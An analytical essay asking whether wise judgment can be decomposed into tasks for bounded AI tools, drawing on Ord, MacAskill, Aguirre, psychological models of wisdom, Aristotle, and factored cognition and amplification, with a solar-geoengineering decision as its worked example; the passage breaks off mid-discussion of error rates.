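# Whether Wise Judgment Can Be Split Into Tasks That Limited AI Tools Perform

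## The question and the argument behind it

Several writers on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) propose that people should, at least for a time, build AI only as a tool, meaning software that summarizes documents, makes forecasts or finds mistakes, and only when someone asks it to. Part of the appeal is safety, since a program with no goals of its own seems easier to control than one that has them. The rest is the hope that people would use the time to think about where humanity ought to be heading, with the tools' help. That hope assumes that wise judgment can be split into tasks a limited program can do, and that little is lost when the results are combined.

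### A period of reflection, with tools

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill call the period of thinking the "long reflection". *What is existential security* quotes Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which divides humanity's future into three phases. Humanity first reaches "existential security", a state in which the risk of extinction or other permanent ruin is low and stays low. The long reflection follows, and humanity sets about achieving its potential only after that. The middle phase gives people time to work out what they truly want before anyone takes a large, irreversible step, such as settling other star systems. Nobody knows how long it should last. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks the idea is terrible, quotes Ord proposing centuries or more, others tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill once suggesting perhaps a million.

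Hanson objects that holding off irreversible change for so long would require something like a world government, and that people who grew up in a static world of debate might never want to leave it. Ord has since replied that he never proposed to stop all change, only to delay the most radical technologies and choices. They disagree about whether the period could or should happen. The two founders of the idea gave rather different answers to the separate question of who or what would do the thinking during it.

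*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reprints at length an interview in which MacAskill said he thought it reckless to tell a set of obedient AIs to figure out what is right and then do it. He preferred that AI systems do moral philosophy and offer people arguments, and perhaps new moral experiences to learn from, while people keep the judgment about right and wrong. He allowed that people might hand over that judgment too, gradually, over a very long time.

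Ord gave his answer more recently, in a comment on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026). Dai, a computer engineer who writes on philosophy and AI risk, had argued that people are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, that they fail to notice how bad they are, and that plausible-sounding arguments easily lead them astray. Dai did not consider lack of time humanity's main problem, and listed "Tool AI" among the partial solutions that people propose too optimistically. Ord was sympathetic to the diagnosis. He had pictured the long reflection as coming before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds. In an ideally managed world, he wrote, people would develop lots of narrower and safer tools to help, such as Wikipedia, theorem provers (programs that find or check mathematical proofs) and Mathematica, a program for doing mathematics.

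Wikipedia stores facts, a theorem prover certifies deductions and Mathematica does algebra. These tools are very different from MacAskill's AI philosophers, because nobody uses them to decide which of two goods matters more. A program that supplies moral arguments has to at least select the ones worth supplying.

Many people besides philosophers now want AI to remain a tool. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), signed by Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and more than 900 others, favours "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" and a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that they can develop it safely and the public strongly supports developing it. Both conditions require many people to reach a considered view on a very hard question.

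The physicist Anthony Aguirre develops the alternative in more detail in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that society could get almost everything it wants from AI without building systems that are at once autonomous, general and highly capable. His closing chapter leaves open the option of going further later, with strong safety guarantees and after a global dialogue, so the restriction may be temporary. In the meantime, he expects tools to improve collective thinking. They could trace a claim back to the data behind it, model the incentives that keep countries from cooperating, mediate disputes, or let an official "talk to a city" by drawing together the views of millions of residents. He also describes composite systems, in which many limited components work together under human supervision. The whole is both general and highly capable,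 although no component comes close to general intelligence. The corresponding claim about judgment, that limited components could together form a system that is both general and highly wise, is much less familiar.

### Language models, tools and agents

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. This training lets it answer questions, summarize and argue in ordinary prose. Claude, made by the company Anthropic, is a language model.

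A bounded tool is an AI system that does a specified task on request, within limits on scope and context, and pursues no goals of its own between requests. For example, an official might give a language model fifty papers on rainfall and ask for a two-page summary. The model returns the summary and does nothing more until somebody asks again. An agent chooses and carries out its own sequence of actions toward a goal. The same model would be an agent if the official gave it a web browser and an email account, told it to find out which governments would support a treaty, and let it decide whom to write to and what to do with the replies.

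So the difference lies in how the system is arranged, and the same language model can be part of either kind of system. Aguirre classifies systems differently. His "Tool AI" includes AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, and an auction bidding bot, which acts on its own but can do little besides bid. The bot chooses its own bids, so by the definitions above it is a very narrow agent.

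Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford researcher, founded the non-profit research laboratory Ought to "leverage machine learning to help people think", according to a grant announcement by Open Philanthropy. On its front page, Ought predicted that machine learning (the technique behind language models) would transform every area of life with abundant data and easily measurable objectives, then asked, "But will it make us wiser?"

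The doubt had a technical basis. Machine learning does best with a well-defined task, plenty of examples and a clear measure of success, all of which the game of Go has. Ought's *Our Mission* explains that thinking through a hard question has none of these in any obvious form. The task itself is unclear, most of the thinking happens in people's heads where no one can record it, and the rewards of thinking well are delayed and rare. Stuhlmüller's examples were whether to have a certain medical procedure and what risks come with deploying a certain AI system. Splitting such questions up is attractive partly because a small piece may have a clear task and a checkable answer even when the whole question has neither.

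### An example: the first deployment of solar geoengineering

Wise judgment means avoiding large errors about what to do when goals conflict, facts are uncertain and the situation is new. Deciding whether to cool the planet on purpose is a strong example. In stratospheric aerosol injection, the best-known form of solar geoengineering, aircraft would release particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect a little sunlight back to space. The particles would fall out of the air within a year or two, so the flights would have to continue to maintain the cooling. If the flights stopped suddenly, the warming they had masked would return quickly.

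The example here is a hypothetical international body that must decide whether to permit the first deployment of climate cooling technology. No such body exists. *Who decides?* (2026), from ARIA, the British research agency spending £56.8 million on climate cooling research, reports that there is still no agreement on who would decide, who would control the technology or on what terms. The case is still plausible. *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026), from the Centre for Future Generations, offers policymakers four scenarios to rehearse, all set in 2036, in which governments may have to make such decisions.

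The body's question seems to contain a good many smaller ones:

- How much would a given quantity of particles cool the planet, and what would it do to rainfall in each region?
- Could anyone measure those effects well enough to tell them from ordinary weather?
- How hot will the world get without deployment?
- Who could afford to go ahead alone, whatever the body decides?
- What does international law allow?
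- How would rival states react, and would some of them treat the technology as a weapon or a bargaining chip?
- Would permission weaken the effort to cut emissions?
- What does the world owe to farmers whose rains fail afterwards, and to people born into a climate that depends on the flights?
- Who would run the programme, and who could stop it?
- What is the best case against whatever decision the body is about to take?

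Specialists already treat several of these as separate jobs. *Solar Radiation Management*, from the French institute Ifri, covers the world without deployment and cites a United Nations forecast that warming may peak between 2.2 and 3.6 °C this century. Four more publications, which appeared between 2 November and 3 December 2026, each addressed another part. Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) examined the geopolitics and described states and companies as increasingly seeking a strategic edge. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) presented research on cost, which found that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) presented legal research and concluded that international law points away from using the technology at all. Kushnir's *Decision-Making on Sunlight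 Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (2026) discussed the instruments that any decision would require. A delegate who had read all five would know a good deal but would still have to work out what the findings meant together.

### The four premises

The decomposition thesis is the claim that people can divide wise judgment into tasks that limited AI tools can do, then combine the results without serious loss. The argument for it has four premises.

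1. Wise judgment has separable components.
2. Someone can split a hard question into self-contained subtasks.
3. Someone can recombine the answers without serious loss.
4. Bounded tools can do every part, including choosing the questions.

The premise about components is easy to confuse with the premise about splitting, but the first concerns an ability and the second concerns a question. A good judge might have several distinct skills, such as knowing the law, forecasting and seeing how things look to an opponent, and still need all of them at once for every part of a particular case. The judge's ability would then have separate components, even though the case could not be divided into tasks that each require only some of them.

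Factored cognition means solving a hard thinking task by splitting it repeatedly into small, self-contained subtasks. A subtask is self-contained if someone can do it well without knowing the larger question it serves. For example, working out which countries could pay for a cooling programme is self-contained if an analyst can do it equally well without knowing whether the client is a body about to vote on permission, an arms-control agency or a student. It might not be, because the voting body might care chiefly about a cheap and clumsy programme lasting two years, and an analyst who did not know about the vote might never estimate the cost of that one. Whether factored cognition works depends on how often such cases arise.

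Recombination needs a standard for when loss is serious, because no summary keeps everything. A reasonable standard is that the loss is serious when the combined verdict contains a large error that one capable judge, considering the whole matter, would have avoided. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, describes such an error as a plan full of clever steps, each well chosen to follow the one before, that together fail to serve the plan's purpose. For example, a body might approve a sound trial, then a sound extension, then a sound method of financing, and find that it had committed the world to a century of flights when it had only wanted time to cut emissions.

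The last premise is the most demanding because of its clause about choosing the questions. If whoever wrote the list of subtasks above had left out the farmers, no later tool would have added them, however well it did its own job. Somebody also has to ask whether the body should choose only between permitting and refusing, when it might order a small trial or a moratorium with an end date. A program that wrote such a list on request and then stopped would still be a bounded tool, but one that kept revising the list as answers came in and sending out new inquiries until it judged them sufficient would be hard to distinguish from an agent.

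### Replacing the judge or helping one

People who hope tools will lead to wiser decisions may have either of two theses in mind. On the strong thesis, tools replace the judge. The body submits its question, and the tools divide it, answer the parts and assemble a verdict that the delegates could adopt unchanged. On the weak thesis, tools perform most of the tasks and people integrate the results. The delegates read the forecasts, the legal opinion and the objections, then argue and make up their own minds.

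MacAskill's first preference, in which AI supplies arguments and people judge, is close to the weak thesis, as is Aguirre's requirement that people not delegate key decisions. Ought describes its work partly as an effort to "help people think", which is also close to the weak thesis, and partly as delegating "high-quality reasoning" to machines, which is more ambitious.

The strong thesis needs all four premises to be true. The weak thesis requires tools to do many of the parts but not all, and the people who combine the answers know the larger question, which a tool working on one part may not. Unlike the strong thesis, however, it needs people who integrate the answers well. Dai's list of human failings is relevant here, because if people reason badly about values and overrate their own competence, the weak thesis leaves the hardest part of the work to them. They may also ignore what the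 tools give them. In two ARIA-funded studies, politics, strategic competition and state sovereignty tended to drive the negotiations over climate cooling, and the participants often overlooked the scientific experts.

The weak thesis is also too easy to defend if "most of the work" means most of the hours, because a library, a calculator and a staff of clerks already do that much of the work behind any large decision. Tools might take over 99% of the body's labour while the wisdom of its decisions still depended almost entirely on the delegates. To be worth defending, the weak thesis has to be that the tools would help the delegates avoid large errors they would otherwise have made.

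## What wise judgment consists of

The first of the four premises is that wise judgment has separable components. Psychologists have listed the components of wisdom for more than thirty years, and their lists overlap a good deal. Aristotle described practical wisdom as much closer to a single ability. Both views may be right, because people can name the parts of an ability even if no part can be used without the others.

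### The psychologists' lists

Paul Baltes and his colleagues in Berlin treated wisdom as expert knowledge about the important and difficult matters of life. To measure it, they asked people to think aloud about invented dilemmas. One dilemma, according to Knowable Magazine, was how to counsel a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married immediately. The team scored the answers on five criteria, which make up the Berlin Wisdom Model: knowledge about life and human nature, knowledge of strategies for dealing with life's problems, attention to a person's circumstances, acceptance that people hold different values, and the ability to handle uncertainty. Each answer came from one person, and the studies did not divide the parts of an answer among several people.

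Robert Sternberg's Balance Theory focuses more on the solutions people reach than on how they think. In Sternberg's view, a wise solution serves a common good by balancing a person's own interests against those of other people and of society, and short-term consequences against long-term ones. It also balances three ways of responding to a situation: adapting to it, changing it and leaving it. For the body deciding on solar geoengineering, these options are literal, since people can live with a hotter climate, cool it, or move away from the hottest places. Sternberg and Glück, in *Wisdom*, suggest judging whether leaders are wise by looking at whom they are trying to benefit. Balancing is hard to assign to a specialist, because an analyst who knows only what the farmers stand to lose has nothing to weigh those losses against.

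Igor Grossmann's model of wise reasoning has four elements: intellectual humility (recognizing the limits of one's knowledge), seeing other people's perspectives, integrating those perspectives, and recognizing uncertainty and change. Grossmann and several colleagues later combined the main theories of wisdom in a "common wisdom model". *A common model is essential for a cumulative science of wisdom* (Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues, 2020) describes this model as having a moral component, which includes pursuing truth and balancing one's own interests with other people's, and a metacognitive one. Metacognition is thinking about, and managing, one's own thinking.

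Other psychologists put character first and count compassion or emotional calm as part of wisdom. In *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, Glück and Weststrate (2022) suggest that researchers have each described a different part of wisdom, and propose a model that joins the parts. In this model, knowledge, metacognition and self-reflection produce wise behaviour in a hard situation only if the person is also open-minded, concerned for others and able to regulate emotion.

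In Glück and Weststrate's model, the value of extra knowledge depends on the other qualities, and with too little of them it may be worth almost nothing. A committee may therefore not be able to make up for indifference to other people by hiring more experts, as it could if the components simply added up. However, Glück and Weststrate built the model to explain existing findings, and they note that surprisingly few researchers have studied how wise people deal with real difficulties.

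In some studies, Americans reasoned more wisely about American politics when they took an Icelander's point of view, and people reasoned more wisely about a problem when they imagined it happening to someone else. An adviser with no stake in the matter may therefore do part of the judging better than the person whose problem it is.

### How the parts regulate one another

The lists say little about how the components work together. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, in *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026), offer an account that does. Grossmann is one of the authors, so it is a development of the wise-reasoning and common models and not independent support for them. They begin with the problems that call for wisdom, which they call intractable because calculation cannot settle them. There are seven kinds, and the decision on solar geoengineering seems to have all of them:

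- *Incommensurable values.* The goods at stake have no common scale, such as a farmer's livelihood and the freedom of later generations to stop the flights.
- *Transformative outcomes.* The decision changes what people want. Those who grow up in an artificially cooled climate may come to prefer it.
- *Radical uncertainty.* Nobody can list all the outcomes or give them probabilities that are better than arbitrary, as with the reactions of rival states.
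- *Chaos.* Small differences at the start become large ones later, as they do in the weather.
- *Nonstationarity.* The process itself changes over time, so that alliances and emissions shift while the programme runs.
- *Situations out of distribution.* The case lies far beyond anyone's experience. No one has ever run such a programme.
- *Computational explosion.* A best answer exists, but finding it would take an infeasible amount of computing, for instance to compare every schedule of flights with every sequence of government responses.

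People approach such problems with what Johnson and colleagues call object-level strategies, which produce candidate answers. Some are rules of thumb, such as avoiding the worst case. Some are narratives, in which a person uses causes and analogies to imagine how events might unfold. Others are formal procedures, such as a risk score. There are many of these strategies, and they give conflicting answers. The geoengineering body also can't apply "avoid the worst case" until somebody decides whether the worst case is a failed deployment or no deployment.

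So a wise person also needs to manage the strategies, and Johnson and colleagues describe three processes for this. Input seeking obtains the information a strategy needs. Conflict resolution selects a strategy when several conflict. Outcome monitoring checks whether the result makes sense. In their example of monitoring, a mother named Willa usually advises her quarrelling children to compromise, but she would question that advice if she saw that one child was taking advantage of the other.

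They call the skills behind these processes perspectival metacognition, which means managing one's own ways of thinking by seeking missing inputs, weighing viewpoints and checking whether results make sense. Their main example is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who does not understand a patient's symptoms. She first shows intellectual humility by recognizing that her usual approaches do not fit the case. She then asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better than she does, and considers whether something unusual about this patient makes his expertise less relevant before deferring to him. She had to choose between two sensible rules, "trust your judgment" and "trust knowledgeable experts", and neither rule covers when to prefer the other.

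Daphne's story already includes a division of labour. The colleague supplies knowledge she lacks, and a risk-scoring program could supply more. Neither has to be wise for her decision to be wise. But the steps that Johnson et al. count as metacognition all happen in Daphne's head, and each uses the result of the previous one.

### Practical wisdom as seeing the whole case

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom from scientific knowledge because practical wisdom concerns particular cases as well as general truths. He thought a young person could excel at geometry but not be practically wise, since familiarity with particulars takes years of experience. He compared the ability to a kind of perception, more like seeing that a figure is a triangle than like seeing its colour. A person trained in this way sees what she should do in a situation. Rules may help in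 the training, but she does not reach her verdict by adding up separate findings.

Aristotle also held that anyone with practical wisdom must also have all the virtues of character, such as courage, generosity and justice. Later philosophers call this the unity of the virtues. The argument for it is that a virtue exercised without the others goes wrong even in its own area. Suppose a generous delegate wants to pay every farmer whose rains fail, and does not notice that the money would come from people with a stronger claim to it. Her generosity goes wrong because she lacks justice, and being more generous would make things worse.

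Many people seem to be brave and unjust, or kind and foolish, which counts against the doctrine. Aristotle answered that such people have natural dispositions toward the virtues but not the virtues in the full sense. His answer is consistent, but it makes the doctrine hard to test, because perhaps hardly anyone has the virtues in the full sense. The forum essay *Notes on Wisdom* gives a weaker version, in which courage and self-control help wisdom by keeping fear, anger or pain from deflecting it. This version threatens the first premise much less. An AI tool that drafts a legal opinion needs no courage to keep fear from distorting the draft, although the delegates may need a lot of courage to act on it.

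Aristotle divided practical wisdom to some extent. He discussed good deliberation separately, and he also described an ability to judge well what another person says about a practical matter, usually translated as "understanding" or "comprehension". He wrote that practical wisdom issues commands about what to do, whereas understanding only judges, which is quite close to the difference between a decision-maker and a critic. But he added that we credit the same people with all these abilities, and he gave no sign that a city could get understanding from one group and good deliberation from another.

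### Large errors, stored experience and intuition

Cotton-Barratt defines wisdom by its results, as thinking or planning that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. This avoids the dispute about wisdom's parts. He wrote that people also need wisdom to notice when an old way of dividing up a subject has a mistaken assumption built into it. His example of a large-scale error was a plan of clever steps whose maker had lost sight of its purpose. Someone who checked this plan one step at a time would find nothing wrong with it. A separate reviewer could catch the error, but only by comparing the whole plan with its purpose.

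Rudolf Laine's account of how wisdom gets its content won the top prize in the essay competition that Cotton-Barratt organized. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* (2024) summarizes his distinction between two ways of solving a problem. Direct optimization means searching through the alternatives on the spot, while amortized optimization means applying the results of past data and computation. A chess player who works through the possible replies is using direct optimization, and one who recognizes a type of position and recalls what usually works is mostly using amortized optimization. Laine argued that much of wisdom is amortized and that culture and writing store it.

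If Laine is right, the part of wisdom that consists of stored experience is easy to separate from the person who has it. A language model is a product of amortized optimization over an enormous amount of human writing, and anyone can consult it. But Laine also argued that stored experience matters less when the world changes quickly, and that AI seems unlikely to fix strategic errors that come from using the wrong paradigm. A first deployment of solar geoengineering would have few precedents to draw on, and if the body deciding on it asked an AI the wrong question, a well-informed answer would probably not correct the mistake.

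The philosopher David Manley, one of the judges, objected to an earlier, bolder version of Laine's claim. He pointed out that following an inherited practice is only sometimes wise, and that the wise follower and the superstitious one both rely on the same stored optimization. The wise one knows that many generations of arrow-makers have improved the method and that she is unlikely to do better from scratch, which is a reason she can state and others can check. Manley added that some ideas survive because they spread well, not because they help anyone.

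I think Manley's objection is right about the premise as well as about the word "wise".

A library or a language model can store experience, but somebody still has to judge whether that experience fits the case at hand, as Daphne did when she weighed her colleague's advice.

Another prize-winner, Oscar Delaney, thought that AI developers should not aim for wisdom yet. In *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'* (2024), he rejected Cotton-Barratt's definition as too close to plain good thinking, and defined wisdom as the ability to form good views about important topics intuitively. He compared it to the network in AlphaGo that suggests promising moves almost instantly, while a slower search explores what would follow from them. The network's output shows which moves are promising but not why, and people would likewise have to take a wise machine's verdicts on faith. Delaney preferred a "Peter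 Singer AI", which would work out the implications of shared moral intuitions in steps that people can check, to a "Dalai Lama AI", full of insights that nobody can verify. People would still make the overall moral judgments.

This is a version of the weak thesis in which machines do the reasoning and people supply the intuition. Delaney's own example shows a difficulty with it. He notes that without the network's suggestions, AlphaGo's search would have far too many continuations to explore. The two parts are separate programs, but the search calls the network many times while choosing a single move. If moral reasoning depends on intuition to the same degree, the tool and the person would have to exchange questions throughout the work, and a report delivered at the end would not be enough.

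### Having parts and using them apart

To say that wisdom can be analysed into components is to say that each component can be assessed separately. The first premise also requires that the components can, at least to some extent, be performed separately. Judges at a singing competition can give separate marks for pitch and rhythm, and the marks may be accurate and useful, but the organizers could not hire one singer for the pitch and another for the rhythm. An electrician and a plumber working on a house can each do their part with only occasional conversation.

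Data on how the measured components vary together are mainly relevant to the claim about analysis. In *How to measure wisdom* (2013), Glück, König and colleagues gave Austrian volunteers three questionnaires and one Berlin dilemma. Other people had nominated 47 of the volunteers as wise. Raters scored the dilemma answers of 94 participants. The table shows some of the study's results, along with others that Glück and Weststrate report. A correlation of 0 means that two scores have no linear relation, and 1 means that one predicts the other perfectly.

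| Scores compared | Correlation | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| The five Berlin criteria with one another | .39 to .76 | Glück and colleagues |
| Total Berlin score with the three questionnaires | .23 to .30 | Glück and colleagues |
| Total Berlin score with empathy | −.01 | Glück and colleagues |
| Recognizing the limits of one's knowledge with the other parts of wise reasoning | .03 to .43 | Glück and Weststrate |
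| Ratings of the same life stories under four theories of wisdom | .70 to .80 | Glück and Weststrate |

Scores on the components of a single test are clearly correlated, though far from perfectly. Any two of the Berlin criteria share about 15% to 58% of their variation (the square of their correlation). Scores on different tests are only weakly related, and Glück and colleagues found little evidence of a strong common factor, meaning one underlying quantity that would explain most of the scores.

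Careless answers and inconsistent raters, which can hide a real relation, do not explain the weak results here. The Berlin score and one of the questionnaires, the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale, correlate at .25, and the standard correction for the unreliability of both raises that only to about .29. Glück and Weststrate attribute the weak results to differences in what the tests ask people to do. They point out that people's life stories about a real conflict or hardship scored similarly whichever theory the raters applied. This is fair evidence that the theories describe related things, but the similar scores may also reflect the raters' general impressions of each story. A thoughtful, well-told story is likely to do well on any list of criteria, and untrained students' ratings of the same stories correlated above .60 with the scores for all four theories.

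None of these figures could establish that each component can work without the others. A high correlation between humility and perspective-taking is compatible with two separate skills that the same upbringing produces, just as people with long arms usually have long legs but can still move an arm without moving a leg. A low correlation is somewhat more informative, because it means that many people have one quality without much of the other. The figure for empathy, for example, makes it hard to believe that knowledge about life and concern for others are one trait in ordinary people. But the people who have the knowledge without the concern may be the ones who, in Glück and Weststrate's model, fail to act wisely.

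The correlations in the table all compare people with one another, so they don't directly show what happens inside one person's judgment. Smith, Dorfman and colleagues note in *Wisdom Reconsidered* that theories of wisdom often assume differences among people have the same structure as judgment within one person, and that researchers have left this assumption largely untested. To test directly whether judgment can be split, an experimenter would have to give its components to different people or programs and count the large errors in their joint verdicts.

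### Which components come apart

Object-level strategies are the easiest to hand over to a tool. A program can calculate a risk score, retrieve precedents or write out a scenario in which the cooling programme fails, and someone can use the result without having produced it. The same is true of much of the knowledge in the Berlin model.

Johnson and colleagues think that engineers might build some of the metacognitive work into separate parts too. Their more speculative proposals include a controller that governs programs for narrower tasks, a standalone "auditor" that criticizes a system's output for inconsistency, and debates between independently trained systems. These designs would make monitoring a separate function, but the monitor would need broad information about the situation. An auditor that checked only for contradictions would probably pass Willa's advice to compromise, because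 the advice is coherent. To flag it, the auditor would need information about how the children had been treating each other.

Seeking inputs is harder to split off as a separate task, because people often discover what they are missing by trying to answer and failing. Daphne called her colleague after she had tried and failed to make sense of the symptoms herself. A separate program could decide to consult someone at that point only if the program attempting the diagnosis accurately reported what it could not explain.

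Resolving conflicts between strategies is the hardest of the three processes to separate from the others. To choose between her judgment and her colleague's, Daphne has to estimate how reliable each is for this patient, so she needs to understand both views and the case. A hospital could replace her choice with a fixed rule, such as letting whoever has treated the patient longest decide, and check its records to see how often the rule would have led to a mistake. The geoengineering body couldn't check such a rule this way because it has no records of earlier deployments.

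## Factored cognition: splitting a question into self-contained parts

The second premise, that someone can split a hard question into self-contained subtasks, is easiest to state exactly in terms of a tree, with the main question at the top, subquestions below it, and smaller subquestions below those. Each question is a node, and the lowest ones are leaves. Suppose that each person has only a short time, say fifteen minutes, to work on a node. For any question that needs wise judgment, the premise then makes two claims:

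1. A tree exists in which a capable person who sees only one node, and the answers to the subquestions directly below it, can answer that node well in fifteen minutes.
2. People who work under the same limits can find such a tree.

A question might have a tree of self-contained sub-questions that nobody can find. For example, anyone who has a mathematical proof can split it into lines that a student can check, even if the student had no chance of discovering it.

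### A person who consults copies of himself

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, described the purest version of the idea in 2016. Hugh has to answer a question and can ask a machine questions of his own. The machine answers each one exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Christiano named the arrangement HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". He thought it was the best available way to specify a person's enlightened judgment precisely, though he said it had plenty of problems.

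HCH is easier to understand from the bottom up. At level 0, Hugh answers alone. At level 1, he can question copies of himself who work at level 0, and at level 2, he can question copies who work at level 1. HCH is the limit as the number of levels grows. Nobody could build that limit, but people could build a tree with a few levels.

Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a finite version in which you have fifteen minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has fifteen minutes but works so fast that you see its answer at once. If each copy can delegate to 100 more, then 10,101 people work on your question for a total of about 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. But you still have only fifteen minutes, so if you use all 100 copies, you have nine seconds per copy to write a question and read the answer.

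Questions in such a tree can include links to long documents, so Hugh can ask about a thousand-page climate report without reading it, and his copies can divide up the pages. With links, a large enough tree could run any computer program, because each person could carry out one small step and pass on the result. If a tree fails at some question, it is probably because the people in it could not work out which steps to take when each had only fifteen minutes.

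### Amplification and distillation

Running a large tree takes far too much work. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed a way to get roughly the same answers from a single trained model. Their method alternates between two steps, usually called amplification and distillation. In amplification, a person answers a question with the help of several copies of a model. She asks a fixed number of subquestions, reading each answer before asking the next, and then writes her own answer to the main question. In distillation, engineers train the model to produce that final answer directly. The process then repeats with the improved model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(M) for a human who answers questions with access to a model M, and defines the simplest version of the method as repeatedly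 training M to imitate Amp(M).

At first the model's answers are random, so the person has to answer questions without its help. The model learns to copy her simplest answers, she uses those to build slightly better ones, and the model learns these too. Together, the person and model continue to give slightly better answers than the model alone. If all goes well, the model eventually approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person.

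Christiano and his co-authors tried this on five puzzles with known answers. In one puzzle, the model received a rule for rearranging 64 objects and had to work out where a particular object would end up after many applications. To find the result of twenty applications, one can find the result of ten and then apply the rule ten more times. The models learned all five puzzles, with at most modestly more training than models that had seen the correct answers. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of splitting per puzzle, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked answers. However, a hand-written program did the splitting, and Christiano and his co-authors say the experiments provide no evidence on whether people can split interesting real-world questions.

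They argue that people probably can, since organizations often outperform individuals, and that a split only has to help a little. If ten copies of a model do 10% better together than one copy, the model still has something to learn from. The second premise requires much more than this, because an answer that is 10% better than a hurried one may still contain a large error that a single judge with enough time would have avoided.

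The finished model may also learn to treat the problem as a whole instead of splitting it. The paper counts this as an advantage because solving the pieces independently can be much less efficient. Success would therefore show that people can use splitting to train a good judge, but not that the judge's own work consists of separate tasks. A delegate who received its verdict would have no tree of smaller answers to inspect.

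Researchers took up factored cognition largely for safety. If a person endorses every step, the reasoning seems less likely to reach a conclusion that people would reject. But the hypothesis that splitting works is about capability, or whether a tree can answer hard questions well. A capable tree could still be dangerous, because people who see only a small piece may not recognize what they are helping with. Someone who calculates how many aircraft a cooling programme needs cannot tell whether the client wants to run the programme or attack it. A tree could also be safe but useless. *An overview of 11 proposals* treats safety as a separate problem and adds a step in which the human, with the model's help, inspects the model during training.

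### How this differs from teamwork

Ought wanted to solve problems with "small and mostly context-free contributions" from people who do not know the big picture. Ordinary teams share more context. A ministry economist estimating the cost of a cooling programme may hear at lunch that the delegates now favour a two-year trial, and change her estimate without being asked. She can also tell her manager that he has asked the wrong question. Wikipedia's volunteers can read the whole article they are editing and know what it is for. Paid crowdsourcing, in which thousands of strangers label photographs, is closer to factored cognition because the labellers need not know the purpose. But an organizer who knows the purpose has designed the labelling task in advance, whereas in HCH the people who receive the pieces also have to decide how to split them further.

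People work in isolation so that everything specific to the case that goes into an answer is written down. Someone who works for fifteen minutes from a written page knows only what is on that page about the case, and doesn't build up unrecorded understanding over weeks. A machine can learn from such records, and anyone can reuse the answer when the same question comes up again.

Isolation also makes the work harder, but it is hard to measure how much by working alone. A person who writes a whole tree alone knows the main question while writing each leaf, and may carry facts from one branch to another without noticing. In a 2018 progress update, Ought reported only informal single-user trials and planned to find out how much harder the work becomes with true isolation. It later ran trials with separate participants.

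### The geoengineering decision as a tree

Christiano and colleagues illustrate splitting with a choice between two designs for a public transit system. They divide it into usefulness, cost and risks, and then into smaller questions, such as which groups of passengers each design would serve badly. The decision whether to permit the first deployment of solar geoengineering can be divided similarly. In the table, "yes" means that a competent person unfamiliar with the main question could answer the smaller question without more information. "With a brief" means that they would need a few extra facts, and "no" means that they would need to know most of the case.

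| Branch | Subquestion | Could a stranger answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| What would the flights do to the climate? | How much would a given tonnage of particles per year cool the planet? | Yes |
| | How would that tonnage change rainfall in each region? | Yes |
| | Which of these changes are serious enough to count against permission? | No |
| What happens without deployment? | How hot will the world be in 2100 under current policies? | Yes |
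| | Would permission weaken efforts to cut emissions? | With a brief: the terms of the permission |
| How would governments react? | Which treaties restrict the release of particles into the upper atmosphere? | Yes |
| | Which states could pay for a programme alone? | With a brief: its size and length |
| | Would rival states see the programme as a threat? | With a brief: who would run it, and who could stop it |
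| Who would gain and who would lose? | How many farmers depend on rain in the regions most affected? | With a brief: the regions |
| | What does the world owe to farmers whose rains fail? | No |
| | How much weight should people born into a cooled climate receive? | No |
| What else could the body decide? | What could a small trial measure within five years? | With a brief: the effects in doubt |
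| | What is the best case against the decision the body is about to take? | No |

Some of these marks are debatable, but the four clear "yes" questions all ask for facts and specify whatever the answer depends on. The five that need a brief are manageable if the person asking knows what to put in it. She can get some of that information from other branches, because the copies in an HCH tree do not have to work at the same time. For example, she can ask about rainfall first and then name the affected regions when she asks about farmers. However, she can include only what she already knows is relevant.

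For the remaining four, the missing context is most of the case. What the world owes the farmers depends on whether they consented, whether their rains would have failed anyway, who benefits from the cooling, and what safer options the body turned down. If the asker includes all of this, the stranger has fifteen minutes to answer something close to the main question. A defender of factored cognition could divide the question further by first asking whether people who impose a risk without consent owe compensation when harm follows. A philosopher could answer that without hearing about the flights, but someone would still need the details to decide how far the general answer applies to these farmers.

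### How errors multiply

A tree with five branches per node and four levels below the main question has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 nodes. At fifteen minutes each, this is about 195 hours of work, which is little for a decision that affects the whole planet. Errors are a bigger problem than time. If each of *n* steps is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and all of them must be right, the whole is right with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, 100 steps are all right about 37% of the time, and 781 steps about 0.04% of the time.

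Repeating each step greatly reduces errors if they are independent. Suppose three people attempt each step, each with a 1% chance of error, and the majority decides. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. This triples the work but cuts the error rate by a factor of more than thirty.

The independence assumption fails when people misunderstand a question in the same way. If the question is what "the programme" would cost, and all three analysts assume a programme lasting a century, they will agree on a figure that is useless to a body considering a two-year one. The last row of the table below is for the case where half of the errors are shared by all three people in this way.

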